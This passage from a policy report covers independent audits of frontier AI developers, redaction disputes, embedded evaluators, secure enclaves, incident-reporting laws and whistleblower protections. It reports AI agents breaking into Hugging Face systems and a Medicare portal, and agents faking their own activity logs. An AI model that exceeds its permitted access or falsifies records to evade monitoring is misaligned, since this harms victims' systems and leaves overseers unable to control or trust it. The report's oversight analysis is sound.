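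This is a strong argument when the danger is speed itself. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An outsider can't tell how much each motive mattered.

An earlier Anthropic document is a better test of whether secrecy hid something the public needed. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and considered that more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

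METR told readers that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

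Disclosing the missing doubt about the factor of two would not have revealed any technique that a rival could copy. A contract could therefore separate information about how large a risk is, and how sure the developer is about it, from information about how the technology works. The auditor could always publish the first kind, while the developer could ask to withhold the second. Some information will belong to both kinds, since a figure for training compute can be both a trade secret and a sign of danger.

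### The October talks over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works on a developer's premises and in its systems for an extended period. METR has tried shorter versions. In 2026 it sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the company's systems for monitoring AI agents, and later sent one person with a Redwood colleague to OpenAI for the same purpose, according to METR's *Updates*. Both visits uncovered new vulnerabilities. Goyal and colleagues describe the policy choice as a spectrum, with a few embedded evaluators who have a lot of access at one end and many outside auditors who have more independence but less access at the other.

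In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have changed its position towards some evaluators.

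The companies feared that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The protections under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators as they worked and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information as standard practice, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

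How an audit contract defines "confidential" greatly affects what the auditor can publish. If the term covers everything non-public, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation, the company can strike out nearly every fact the auditor learned inside, even without a right to approve the text. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A narrower definition would list what the developer may protect, such as weights, customer data, unreleased training methods and instructions for causing harm.

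Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical for people to trust the results. Anthropic could approve Faculty's reports if it treats Faculty as a new firm.

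In September, evaluators published an open letter asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed that month, also calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

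### Working through the clauses

| Clause | Hugging Face investigation | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July | Speed of progress, AI's share in it, possible bottlenecks |
| Payment | No fee; about $400,000 in API credits | No fee; free tokens |
| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers | About 15 interviews, plus regular meetings with two specialists |
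| Data | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board; no access to the main model | Internal data, with some items withheld |
| Redaction | Anything non-public except scope and terms | Anything non-public |
| What the auditor could disclose about redactions | Whether important information was missing | Whether Anthropic had redacted, and whether findings depended on it |

A fixed list of questions protects the developer from an open-ended search, but it also stops the auditor from following up on unexpected findings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge. A contract could allow this by letting the auditor propose new questions and publish any that the developer refuses.

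In both cases the developer invited the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also recommend urgently studying ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A licensing body could also keep a list of qualified auditors and assign them to companies.

METR relies on donations and had secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few auditors could raise as much. The credits used in six days at OpenAI were worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an entire limited audit, so a smaller auditor might have to accept free computing from the developer or do without. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The contract should fix the amount of free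 computing in advance and guarantee both computing and access until the agreed end date, whatever the auditor finds.

The proposal to have employees watch evaluators is a bad idea for interviews, because few engineers will criticise their employer in front of a colleague. It makes sense when evaluators are reading confidential documents, so the contract could require observers for that work and allow private conversations with staff.

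The proposed ban on working at two companies at once limits leaks, but it could tie an evaluator's career to one developer and divide a small pool of experts. Cooling-off periods, a milder alternative, would make people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend them together with mandatory disclosure of financial ties. METR already commits to disclosing in its assessments any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

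Before publication, the developer needs a chance to correct errors and identify confidential information. A fixed period, perhaps ten business days, would stop the developer from using this review to delay the report. It could also publish a reply. Public disagreement need not end an auditor's access. In May, METR (2026) published its view that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey it relied on provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR eleven weeks of access later that year.

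### Rooms, remote code and secure enclaves

Developers have reason to worry about leaks even from careful auditors. METR disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents that year. Attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit the damage from any leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

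Technical arrangements can reduce how much the developer has to trust the auditor. The simplest is an on-site room, where auditors read documents on the developer's machines and leave without copies. This protects files from theft and from weak security at the auditor's office, but auditors can still remember what they read. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI model summarise material too sensitive to share. The errors in the Hugging Face analysis are a reason to check such summaries against random samples of the originals.

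Alternatively, the developer can run the auditor's code on its own servers, which is the "de facto" white-box access that Casper and colleagues proposed. This protects the weights from the auditor, but the auditor has to trust that the developer ran the right code on the right model. Investigators relied on OpenAI in a similar way for data. Their dataset left out about 18.8 million other entries that shared the message board's storage, so they worked with an OpenAI researcher to examine these entries and confirm that they did not look like deliberate messages.

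A secure enclave could protect both sides. It is a protected area of a processor in which code can run on data that neither the operator nor the visitor can read in full. An audit inside one could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditor inspect the test code and agree on what it may output.
2. The enclave loads the code, and the chip signs a statement (an attestation) identifying exactly what it loaded.
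3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions.
4. The enclave decrypts them inside the protected area and runs the test.
5. Only the agreed output leaves, such as a pass or fail for each task.

The auditor can't copy the weights, and the developer can't read the questions and train the model to answer them. Limiting the output is essential, because dishonest test code could hide stolen data there. A pass or fail result for each of 4,750 tasks takes up about 600 bytes, while the weights of a model with 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes. At that rate, copying the weights would take more than a billion audits. But 600 bytes is enough to leak a small secret, such as the model's parameter count, so the developer still has to read the test code.

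The enclave also can't show that the weights inside it belong to the model that customers use. For that, the developer would have to publish a commitment to the released weights, and the enclave would have to check the weights inside it against that commitment.

| Arrangement | Protects | From whom | Experience so far | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site room | Files and transcripts | Outside thieves, and auditors who might copy them | Investigators worked on OpenAI's premises in 2026 | People remember what they read |
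| Auditor's code on the developer's servers | Weights and raw data | The auditor | OpenAI staff helped examine data outside the investigators' dataset | The developer could run the wrong code or model |
| Secure enclave | Weights and test questions | The auditor and the developer, respectively | Recent AI chips have the basic feature | Attacks by states, and secrets hidden in the output |

Charnock and colleagues found no outside white-box tests of closed frontier models, so a first trial of an enclave could use a model with public weights. If the enclave failed, no secret weights would leak. The UN's scientific advisers doubt that the underlying technology would withstand every attack by a state, but a developer that mainly fears a careless auditor needs less protection.

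None of these arrangements would have resolved the dispute over METR's report on Anthropic, because METR had already seen the evidence and the dispute was over what everybody else could see. An enclave might help a little by letting a second auditor repeat METR's calculations on the same sealed data and publish only whether the results hold.

### Settling disputes over redactions

In 2025 Anthropic let METR, an outside reviewer, read the full text of a report on whether its models might sabotage its work. METR (2025) found the report's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. The following March, METR (2026) judged the redactions in a similar report by four criteria: their general nature and scope, whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them, whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material.

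A contract could turn those criteria into a public record with one entry for each redaction. For the coding assistant, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What is missing | Two paragraphs on how training scored completed tasks |
| Developer's reason | A competitor could copy the scoring formula |
| Auditor's view | Accepts removing the formula, but objects to removing the fact that it never checked whether tests had run |
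| Effect on the conclusions | None on the rate of false claims; the explanation depends on it |
| Who has the full text | The auditor, the developer's board and the regulator |
| Decision | The formula stays out and the disputed fact goes back in |
| Next review | In 12 months, or when the developer publishes the method |

Such a record lets readers judge how much of an argument is missing and makes vague reasons for secrecy look bad. It can't force a developer to restore anything, so someone other than the developer has to make the decision in the second-last row. An opinion article in the Financial Express proposes that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold when disclosure could enable harm. The evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement would stay on record.

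The contract should name the reviewer before the audit starts, because the two sides are unlikely to agree on one during a dispute. It should also set a deadline and a default for unresolved disputes. For example, the auditor could publish the conclusion on schedule and leave out the disputed details until the reviewer decides. The reviewer would need the same protections against leaks and conflicts of interest as the auditor, and few people understand frontier AI but have no ties to its developers.

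A reviewer would probably have upheld many of Anthropic's redactions, since a competitor would want a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. The public would still have gained a second opinion on whether the redacted evidence supported METR's conclusions.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. Outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Thezvi thinks Congress should see METR's full 100-page report on Anthropic and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion to subpoena the company. The report already exists, so nobody would have to repeat the eleven weeks of work behind it.

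## Learning of incidents through mandatory reports and whistleblowers

Audits take place at agreed times, but an AI agent can break into somebody else's computers at any time. The victim may notice the break-in without knowing whose agent was responsible. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it with one of its own tests. Authorities therefore need the developer to report such incidents, or someone inside the company to report them if the developer doesn't.

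### What the law counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
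2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers narrowed the bill in 2025 so that some categories cover only incidents that actually cause harm.

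The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm, since a single death or serious injury counts as a "serious incident". The term also covers serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Act's duties take effect in stages and differ between high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, and general-purpose models with systemic risk.

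| | Deadline | When it starts | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | When the developer discovers the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | When the developer establishes that an incident happened, or has reason to believe so | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | When the provider becomes aware of the incident | National authorities |
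| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary Code of Practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Under the Code, when the provider learns that its model was involved | The Commission's AI Office |

Both states also require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

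When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. A developer in California can argue that it is still working out whether it has discovered a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, leaves less room for this argument, because its 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

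### Two breaches that nobody had to report

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, so only California's fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the agents had arguably used deceptive techniques, and that the test was designed to bring out hacking skills rather than an attack on a real company. They considered the last condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. On 10 August, an Office of Emergency Services official told a hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month, the outside investigators reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle whether catastrophic risk was materially higher.

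Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a report only after the developer has decided whether an agent used deception and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, even though reports are meant to help answer such questions. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily and has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

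The second case began in June, when OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct much of what followed.

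| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing old runs | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tips | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia finds the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | Its staff confirm the flaw | 89 |
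| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 93 |

OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Counting from 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 27 August and a 72-hour deadline by 15 August, either of which would have saved weeks. But a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the first 55 days, because that delay depended on how soon OpenAI searched its own records.

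The American definition would probably not have covered the Medicare breach anyway, because the breach injured nobody and the agent got round the portal's defences rather than OpenAI's. Even if California's law had applied, the report would have gone to a state emergency office with no duty to tell the Australians.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they currently decide for themselves whether to report breaches by their agents, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government has accepted a recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026) and plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

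### A definition that would have caught both

A legislator could base the duty on what the agent did instead of the harm that followed:

> A developer must report any event in which an AI model or agent that it is training, testing or using internally: (a) bypasses a technical barrier to enter a computer system or account, or to reach non-public data, without the owner's permission; (b) reaches a network that the developer meant to keep it off; or (c) disables, evades or falsifies the developer's monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour. This duty applies whether or not anyone intended the event or suffered harm. The reporting period starts when the developer has reason to believe the event took place.

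The Hugging Face breach meets (a) and (b), and the Medicare breach meets (a) even though that agent had permission to use the internet. A full statute would also cover stolen weights, which Arnold and Llerena want developers to report even when the theft has harmed nobody. The draft leaves out agents that customers run, because people often misuse them deliberately and the developer may see little of what the agents do. A developer could cover these agents in a quarterly summary.

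The staff time that mandatory reporting takes depends mainly on how many alarms staff have to check. Suppose a developer runs a billion agent tasks a year, a realistic number given that OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If its monitoring software flags one task in a million, and each alarm takes two hours to check, the 1,000 alarms take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. If the software flags one in 10,000, checking takes 200,000 hours, or more than 100 full-time jobs. The duty to report should therefore apply to events that the developer has reason to believe happened, not to every alarm.

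Clause (c) would probably produce the largest number of trivial reports, for example when an agent switches off a log to save disk space. A regulator with rulemaking power could exempt such cases once it understood them. It could also reduce paperwork by requiring only a one-page notice at first, and a full report when the emergency is over or when officials ask for one. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar two-step process for cases where quick reporting would interfere with stopping the incident.

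A more serious problem is that developers might stop looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old runs, and a company that never does this is unlikely to find such breaches. The law could require regular searches of past activity and treat companies that report promptly more leniently. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies there are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report in time.

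### Who should hear, and what the public should learn

The affected organisation should hear about an incident first, because the flaw may still be unfixed. The regulator needs the same notice, and so does the national cybersecurity agency if the victim is a public body. Each needs a contact point that someone monitors. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that the Australian minister responsible for Services Australia admitted that staff checked the contact mailbox only once a day and that it received hoaxes.

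California and New York require a report to include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena propose that investigators ask how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took, whether there had been earlier warnings, and how the developer planned to restart testing safely. Those questions would make a good outline for the full report.

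Victims and other members of the public can also report incidents to the two state offices. The offices must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. Since a victim may be the first to notice an attack, victims' reports deserve the same attention as developers' reports.

Both states exempt individual reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027 (State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*), and New York's a year later. California's may be nearly empty if even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. So few companies train frontier models that useful details could also reveal which company an incident involved. The states might do better to publish a short account of each confirmed incident,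 with the developer's name, as soon as the victim has fixed the flaw. Technical details that would help an attacker could stay confidential.

### Evidence that investigators need afterwards

AI forensics is the work of establishing, after a breach, what the agent did, which model it was, and why it acted that way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* ranks the evidence by how quickly it disappears and recommends collecting the shortest-lived first. The contents of the chips' memory come first because they can be gone within a single request. Much of the shortest-lived evidence survives only if the developer was already recording it.

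| Evidence | What it can show | How it gets lost | What a law could require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete prompt, including the developer's instructions and any documents the agent read | What the agent was trying to do and what it knew | Disappears after the request unless the system logs it | Logs of the full input |
| Tool calls and network traffic | What the agent did, and in what order | Passes by unless recording is already on | Continuous records that agents can't alter |
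| Agent's memory and document store | Which notes or files influenced it | Changes as agents and staff add to it | A dated copy as soon as anyone suspects an incident |
| Model version and settings | Which system acted | The developer updates or retires the model | A version number in every log entry and a sealed copy of the model |
| Training data and history | Where the behaviour may have come from | Lasts well, but usually only the developer has it | Preservation, and disclosure to investigators |

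Agents in the Hugging Face case falsified logs, so the records need to be on a separate system that agents can't write to. In the Medicare case, if the developer had deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have had nothing left to find on day 55. A year seems a reasonable minimum for keeping records of tool calls, which take up far less space than copies of a model.

Even with good records, investigators may not reach a firm conclusion. The same model can behave differently when they replay the same input, and the developer may have changed it since the incident. The paper therefore calls for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between an observed action and the exact model, settings and stored data behind it. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't yet define such a link.

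Incident investigators need access as much as auditors do. In the paper's invented example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can trace this with high confidence to corrupted training examples. The firm, which has logs but no weights, can rule out some other explanations. A regulator that sees only the assistant's answers can show that they were harmful, but not why the assistant gave them. An incident law should therefore give investigators a right to the developer's evidence.

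### What whistleblowers can safely report

A developer might fail to report an incident as required, or know of a danger that it has no duty to report. Overseers may then depend on an employee to tell them, and that employee risks being fired. California protects two kinds of whistleblowing, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the law, including a failure to report a critical safety incident. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

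In both cases the employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, which is much easier to show than that the belief is true. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who has used it, and share the disclosures with directors every quarter.

Conduct that is risky but lawful can easily fall outside this protection. The danger has to count as a catastrophic risk, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Cyberattacks that a human directs don't count, however large. An engineer who expects a model to cause 20 deaths, or hundreds through many separate accidents, may have no protection unless the company is also breaking a law. These rules don't protect contractors, although developers often use contractors for safety testing.

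The narrow definition of an incident further weakens whistleblower protection. If the Hugging Face breach was not reportable, OpenAI would not have violated the reporting duty by keeping it secret, and an employee who revealed it couldn't claim protection for exposing a violation of that duty. The employee might argue instead that the intrusion broke a computer-crime law, but it's unclear how such laws apply to an agent that nobody told to attack. A wider reporting duty would therefore also protect more whistleblowers.

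New York's final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the state's general whistleblower law is in some ways broader than California's, because it covers contractors and significant dangers to even one person.

### The October dismissals at OpenAI

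At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak says OpenAI explained the firing only verbally, citing how Korbak had communicated with METR, and never specified which messages it meant. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak adds that talking to METR was part of the job, and suspects the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, who denies sharing any intellectual property, says OpenAI objected to too much contact with outside safety organisations. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email that Wang had once needed for work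 and could not get the IT department to remove. These accounts appear in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). All three warned that the firings had frightened their former colleagues.

OpenAI says an internal investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including continued work with outside evaluators.

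The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and a company can have a good reason to fire someone who has also raised valid concerns. Under California's law, if an employee shows that protected whistleblowing probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway.

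These researchers might have difficulty showing that what they did was protected. California's law covers disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or certain colleagues at the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, even when the employer has invited them in. Korbak's internal warnings fit the law better, if Korbak had reasonable cause to believe that losing monitoring posed a catastrophic danger.

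Legislators could close this gap by protecting good-faith communication with any evaluator the developer has agreed to work with. The audit contract could also help by specifying what the developer's staff may share. If the developer dismissed one of the evaluator's contacts on its staff during the audit or within a year of it, the developer could be required to give the regulator written reasons, and the regulator could ask for the evidence.

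## Giving oversight legal force

METR examined OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 at their invitation, and either company could have refused without breaking any law. A government that wants such access every year from every large developer has to make it mandatory. It can do this in several ways, which differ in how fast they work and in what a company loses by refusing.

### Five routes to an obligation

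| Route | Who can create it | How fast | If a company refuses | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | The companies, often at a government's urging | Days or weeks | Bad publicity | The company stops keeping it |
| Government contract or purchasing condition | Any public body that buys AI | At the next purchase or renewal | It loses the sale | The contract expires or the buyer drops the condition |
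| Executive order | The president | Days to sign, months to carry out | Usually nothing, unless an existing statute provides a penalty | The same or a later president revokes it |
| Export-licence condition | The Commerce Department, under existing export law | Days, if it issues an interim rule | The chips can't legally be exported | Commerce changes the rule |
| Statute | A legislature | Months or years | Fines, court orders, sometimes prison | Repeal, a court ruling, or a federal law that overrides a state's |

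Governments can set purchasing conditions without passing a new law. A defence ministry or a health service can refuse to buy any model that lacks a recent independent audit, and can write a right of inspection into the contract. But these conditions affect only companies that want the business, so they don't reach a developer that keeps its most powerful model for its own use.

An executive order's legal force depends on the statutes behind it. President Biden's 2023 order, which was in force for less than 15 months, could require developers to report large training runs because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

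Export licences are much stronger, and officials can change the terms quickly. Commerce issued its rule on rented chips on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. But officials can loosen controls just as easily. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Jensen Huang. By May 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Export licences also give the government no power over a developer that buys its chips in the United States and trains its models there.

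### The White House accord and the unpublished framework

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

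1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended), and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

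This is a sensible design, and banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that skips the third layer faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board. The accord also did not settle the dispute over what embedded evaluators may publish.

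A pledge can gain some legal force indirectly. If a company tells customers or investors that it has controls it doesn't have, it may break consumer-protection or securities law. These laws punish deception, so they do little about a company that openly abandons its pledge.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary framework under which developers deal with the government before they deploy a frontier model, according to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Developers can give officials pre-release access for up to 30 days. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft, adds that the order explicitly prohibits any new mandatory licence or clearance for releasing models.

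Thirty days contain 20 to 22 business days, so the order's maximum is about the same as the minimum Charnock and colleagues suggest for their lowest level of access.

The idea of testing before release predates the order. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. As of June 2026 Congress had still not formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. An administration could therefore redirect or close it fairly easily.

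Four months after the order, the administration still had not published the framework. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether developers that join can still share models with other governments. A voluntary test can work almost like a licence if companies that depend on the government for contracts or export permits don't dare to refuse it. When the rules are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a developer followed them or whether officials treated its rivals the same way.

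### Audits in Illinois and fines in Europe

SB 315, signed in July 2026, made Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier-AI safeguards. The audits begin in 2028. Anthropic and OpenAI took part in negotiating the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Their involvement presumably made the law easier to pass, but it may also mean that the law requires little that the two companies were unwilling to do.

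A compliance audit is only as strict as the safeguards it covers. If a developer promises to run five tests before each release, the auditor checks whether it ran them, not whether five are enough. A developer with a poor safety plan can therefore pass the audit every year.

The European Commission has broader powers over general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce them with fines. Under the AI Act, it can go through these steps:

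1. **Demand information.** Article 91 lets the Commission require documents and other information from a provider.
2. **Evaluate the model.** If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
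3. **Request changes.** Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. **Fine the provider.** Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The fines apply to refusals at each of the first three steps as well as to breaches of the provider's main duties. A company that withholds documents or blocks an evaluation can be fined even if the Commission has no proof that its model is dangerous. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million.

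These powers have limits. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission gets a model withdrawn from the EU market, people elsewhere can keep using it. The Commission must also be willing to confront a large foreign company, and the delays to the EU's methane rules show that this willingness can fade.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

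The United States has no federal equivalent. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. It sorts developers into three tiers, each with its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model by the time of release; incident reports |
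| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | A published safety framework, a yearly compliance audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

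The spending test covers some young companies that a revenue test like California's would miss, but a laboratory must meet both tests, so a laboratory without sales would stay in the lowest tier. Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

The bill defines an incident more broadly than the states do. Stolen weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt, so OpenAI would have had more trouble arguing that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable.

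The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks compliance. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to access all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to read the records on site without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

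The draft is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the system, sees the redacted material. One paragraph gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the audit report, but another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Congress should settle this before auditors and developers begin to argue over it.

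For the very large developers, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The bill defines good enough as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. Read as a simple expected-value test, this could permit a great deal. Suppose a model promises benefits worth $200 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is:

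0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion

The model passes, even though any damage may fall on people who don't benefit. The test also requires the verifier to estimate economic benefits, which has little to do with judging whether a model is safe.

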